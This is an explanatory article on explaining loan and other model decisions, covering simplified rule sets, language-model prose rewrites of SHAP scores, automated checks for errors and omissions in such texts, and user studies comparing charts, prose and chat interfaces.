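Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least one of twelve rules. Each rule combines a source of income (a salary, a pension or rental income) with a form of security (a home, savings, a guarantor or life insurance). Fay has a salary, a home and savings, so she meets two rules, "salary and home" and "salary and savings".

If the software shows only these two, she has to read four conditions instead of 24. She can tell that she could sell her home and still get the loan if she kept her savings. But she can no longer tell what would happen if she retired. Without a salary she would meet neither of the rules she sees, so she might expect a refusal, although the hidden rule "pension and home" would get her the loan. Showing only matching rules also doesn't work for refused applicants, because they match none.

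A penalty on size shortens the rule set for everyone. Imagine that 30 of 1,000 past applicants were approved only because they had a guarantor or life insurance. Dropping the six rules that mention these would create an error of 3%. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, the full set totals 0.12 and the shorter one totals 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09, so the algorithm chooses the shorter one. Fay can now see that she could retire, but she can no longer tell whether her brother, who has a salary and a guarantor but no other security, would get a loan. He would, but the remaining rules suggest that he wouldn't.

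Confalonieri and colleagues suggest that ontologies could also group features into more abstract concepts. All twelve rules would then become "approve if the applicant has a regular income and security", with no loss of fidelity. But someone who doesn't know that life insurance counts as security would have to look it up, and defining new terms separately made people slower in the alien experiments by Lage and colleagues.

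## Does rewriting an explanation in plain language improve understanding?

A language model can turn a bar chart, a rule or a heatmap into a few sentences. Ideally this changes only the form of the explanation, but the text can omit details or add reasons that the original doesn't contain.

### How a language model writes the text

Plain-language rewrites usually start from a table of SHAP scores. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, give a language model one row per feature, with its description, its score, its value in the case being explained and its average value. They instruct the model to write at most ten sentences that state the prediction, explain the four most important features and end with a summary. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, use three features and add the typical values among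 accepted applicants.

Other systems give the language model more context or limit what it does. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) lets developers supply plain feature names, the model's purpose and the reader's level of expertise. It also gives ChatGPT an explanation of the symbols in SHAP charts, because ChatGPT had sometimes confused the base value with the prediction. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a tool for comparing explanations of text models, uses the language model only to put existing scores into words, because a language model's own account of a decision can be wrong.

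A plain-language version of a rule has to keep every cut-off and join the conditions with the same "and" or "or". To explain a heatmap, a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, can work directly from the image. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) instructed such a model to say what the heatmap shows, how to read its colors and what it means for the case at hand. Anyone who wants to check the resulting text still needs the numbers behind the heatmap.

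### One set of scores, two paragraphs

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 100 and approves those who score at least 50. Gita scores 28, and SHAP divides the difference of −32 from the base value of 60 among five features.

| Feature | Gita's value | SHAP score | Share of all points, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | −24 | 48% |
| Loan term | 60 months | −12 | 24% |
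| Income | $52,000 | +8 | 16% |
| Time in current job | 9 years | −5 | 10% |
| Savings | $4,000 | +1 | 2% |

A faithful paragraph could read:

> The model gave Gita 28 points, and approval requires 50. The model starts from 60 points. Her three missed payments lowered her score most, by 24 points. The 60-month loan term lowered it by 12, and her income of $52,000 raised it by 8. Nine years in the same job lowered it by 5, and savings of $4,000 raised it by 1.

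A more fluent paragraph could read:

> Gita's three missed payments counted most against her, probably because she had taken on too much debt. The long loan term added to the risk. Her solid income and nine years of steady work counted in her favor but did not make up for her difficulties with money.

The second paragraph gets one sign wrong, because the long time in one job lowered Gita's result. He and Martens detect such errors automatically. A language model extracts each feature's rank, sign and value, such as Gita's nine years, from the text, and an ordinary program compares them with the table. To check the size of each score as well, the text must contain numbers, because words such as "slightly" and "minor" are hard to put in order.

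The fluent paragraph also leaves out her savings. A program can measure omissions by the share of the total score that the text covers:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_{i\in T}|\phi_i|}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}$$

Here *T* is the set of features in the text and φ<sub>i</sub> is the score of feature *i*. The fluent paragraph covers 49 of 50 points, or 98%, so this omission hardly matters. The texts in *NEURON* (2026), a system that explains clinical predictions, covered 94% of the SHAP total.

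The invented debt can pass all of these checks because it is attached to a feature that the text otherwise describes correctly. The score shows that missed payments lowered the model's output, but not why Gita missed them. Someone has to trace every claim back to the input to catch such additions. A sample text from Dwiyanti and colleagues has the same problem. It explains a patient's high liver enzyme level as "possibly due to alcohol use", although the data contained only laboratory results and demographic details.

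Even the faithful paragraph contains no more information than the scores, so Gita can't tell from it whether she would have got the loan without the missed payments.

### How often the text is wrong

He and Martens started with 100 texts that DeepSeek-V3 wrote about predictions such as exam results, credit and diabetes. They chose the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement. Thirty-one texts had at least one wrong rank, sign or value. Ranks were right 90% of the time, signs 96% and values 99%, but a vague or missing value counted as correct.

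They then had language models revise the texts using the checker's feedback. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both writer and checker, the number of faulty texts fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. (It started at 30 because this checker read one text differently.) Some of the remaining faults in these experiments were the checker's mistakes.

When the researchers added a model that suggested smoother wording, the feature ranks in the texts became less accurate than at the start, and 25 to 28 of the texts were still faulty after two revisions. Some suggestions grouped similar features, which changed their order. Others reversed a feature's sign to fit common sense.

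Scores with surprising signs also caused errors in the original texts. In one case, a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the text presented it as a disadvantage. An error like this can keep readers from noticing a score that defies common sense, and such a score may reveal a flaw in the prediction model.

Van den Bulck and colleagues found that such errors don't affect everyone equally. They had five language models explain unfavorable decisions about credit, employment and education. Certain feature values triggered plausible but false statements, and these values were more common in some social groups. When the prompt disclosed attributes such as sex or race, some groups also got less explanation or a more negative description. Using a more faithful language model removed the differences in accuracy, and withholding the attributes removed most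 of the other differences.

### Familiar words, selection and context

Prose can give context that charts leave out. In an example from Van den Bulck and colleagues, an applicant reads that the requested term is 48 months, compared with about 18 months among approved applicants. A bar with a score of +0.135 doesn't show that comparison. Prose can also point out which information matters. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people weren't told that they could ignore six of the eight coefficients, and a single sentence might have made this clear. Sentences also helped people reject wrong suggestions in the simulated car, although researchers had written those sentences by hand.

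Dwiyanti and colleagues tested whether adding familiar words and context makes SHAP charts easier to understand. Five laypeople and two doctors used a five-point scale to rate explanations of a model that predicts liver disease. The laypeople's average rating rose from 1.55 for the chart alone to 2.64 with a generic text and 3.28 with a text that used the added context. The doctors' ratings for the same three versions were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2, and they preferred concise texts. With only seven participants, the study is little more than a pilot.

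In August 2026, Truss and colleagues recruited 128 people online for a much larger study. Of these, 59% said they used explainable-AI tools at least weekly. Each person saw seven explanations twice, once as a picture alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. Half saw all the versions with text first. After each version, participants rated the statement "I understand how the model works" and their trust in the prediction from 1 to 5. The table also includes reading times from an earlier study that had 63 participants and used texts by GPT-4o.

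| Measure | Picture alone | Picture and text |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 |
| Median time on the page | 21.4 s | 22.7 s |
| Median time on the page, 2025 study | 21.4 s | 41.1 s |

The gains in understanding and trust ratings were both statistically significant, but not everyone's ratings rose. About 56% of participants gave higher average ratings for understanding with the text, and 26% gave lower ones. The gain in trust is less certain than the gain in understanding. When the researchers compared different people, using only the first half of each session, understanding was still 0.35 points higher with the text, but the difference in trust shrank to 0.10 and was no longer significant. This comparison is less precise because it uses half the data.

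The reading times raise doubts about what the ratings measure. The text about a defective circuit board has almost 200 words and would take about 50 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Yet the median time on that page, including rating time, was 14.8 seconds, slightly less than for the picture alone. This scenario also had the largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points. Some people may have skimmed for the one sentence they needed, but many can't have read the whole text. The text also mentioned that heatmaps had improved inspectors' accuracy, which is a reason to trust the system but doesn't explain the decision. The overall gains remained when the researchers left out the three scenarios with such performance figures.

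The study can't show whether prose helps more with some data types than with others. Understanding rose by 0.53 points for images, 0.35 for tables and 0.19 for text. But there were five table scenarios and only one each for images and text, so any difference could come from the particular task or picture rather than the data type. People also rated the text scenario easiest to understand overall, which left less room for improvement.

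Participants did not have to answer questions about the models. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could make people think they understand when they don't, and they recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks. The study is good evidence that people feel better informed, but weak evidence that they are, because ratings have been a poor guide to performance in other experiments.

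### Does fluent text help predict a model?

A stricter test is whether the text helps someone predict what a model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports such a test with three language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A scoring method identified the part of each passage that most influenced the answer. One type of explanation quoted the top sentence in a fixed template, beginning "The model mainly relies on". In another, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the top-ranked evidence as a fluent sentence. GPT-5-mini, standing in for a human reader, then predicted the same model's answer to a different question about the passage.

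The quoted sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 9.9 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the model. The fluent version raised it by only 1.7 to 2.4 points, perhaps because rewriting dropped details that the quotation kept. Quoting a single influential word hardly helped, so a rigid template also needs useful content. These results may not carry over to people, who might find the fluent version easier to follow.

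Other experiments test explanations that a language model gives of its own answers and that aren't based on scores. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that these explanations helped predict how a model would summarize news, but had much room for improvement for medical suggestions. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained models to explain their behavior and had five other models use the explanations to make predictions. Explanations from the trained models helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse, because the explanations made confident, specific claims about what would change the behavior, and these were often wrong.

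None of these experiments compares how well people predict the model's output when they see the same scores in a chart or in prose. That comparison would measure the effect of rewriting most directly.

### Asking questions in a chat

In a chat, readers can ask for the explanation they need instead of getting one fixed text. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then could change their decision after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got no explanations. The others could use SHAP scores, counterfactuals, a decision path and two other tools, through a dashboard or one of three chats.

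| Interface | Agreed with the AI | Kept a correct decision when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Chat with set questions | 89% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chat that also addressed the user's own reasons | 85% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| Free chat with GPT-4 | 89% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

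Every type of explanation made people more likely to abandon a correct decision, and the GPT-4 chat did so significantly more than the dashboard. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although people spent almost three times as long with GPT-4 as without explanations.

The researchers measured understanding by comparing the SHAP ranking with the three features that people named as most important to their own decision. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the three other groups with explanations. The measure is imperfect because someone could understand the AI and still prefer other criteria. The paper's tests showed no significant advantage in understanding for chats over the dashboard, although its abstract says that chats led to better understanding.

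He et al. note that an earlier chat system, TalkToModel, improved people's performance, so the outcome may depend on the design and the task. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of alerts about attacks on drones, people rated a chat slightly higher than a dashboard for understanding (3.78 against 3.68) but were no more accurate with it. However, they agreed with the AI at exactly the same rates as people in the loan study (74%, 86% and 89%), so it would be risky to treat the drone study as independent confirmation.

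People using a chat can also confuse the language model with the classifier it is explaining, as some participants did in their comments in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), a small exploratory study. Someone who makes this mistake may take a fluent answer as a sign that the classifier works well. The study's dashboard kept the classifier and the interface visually separate, which may have helped people judge how far to trust each.
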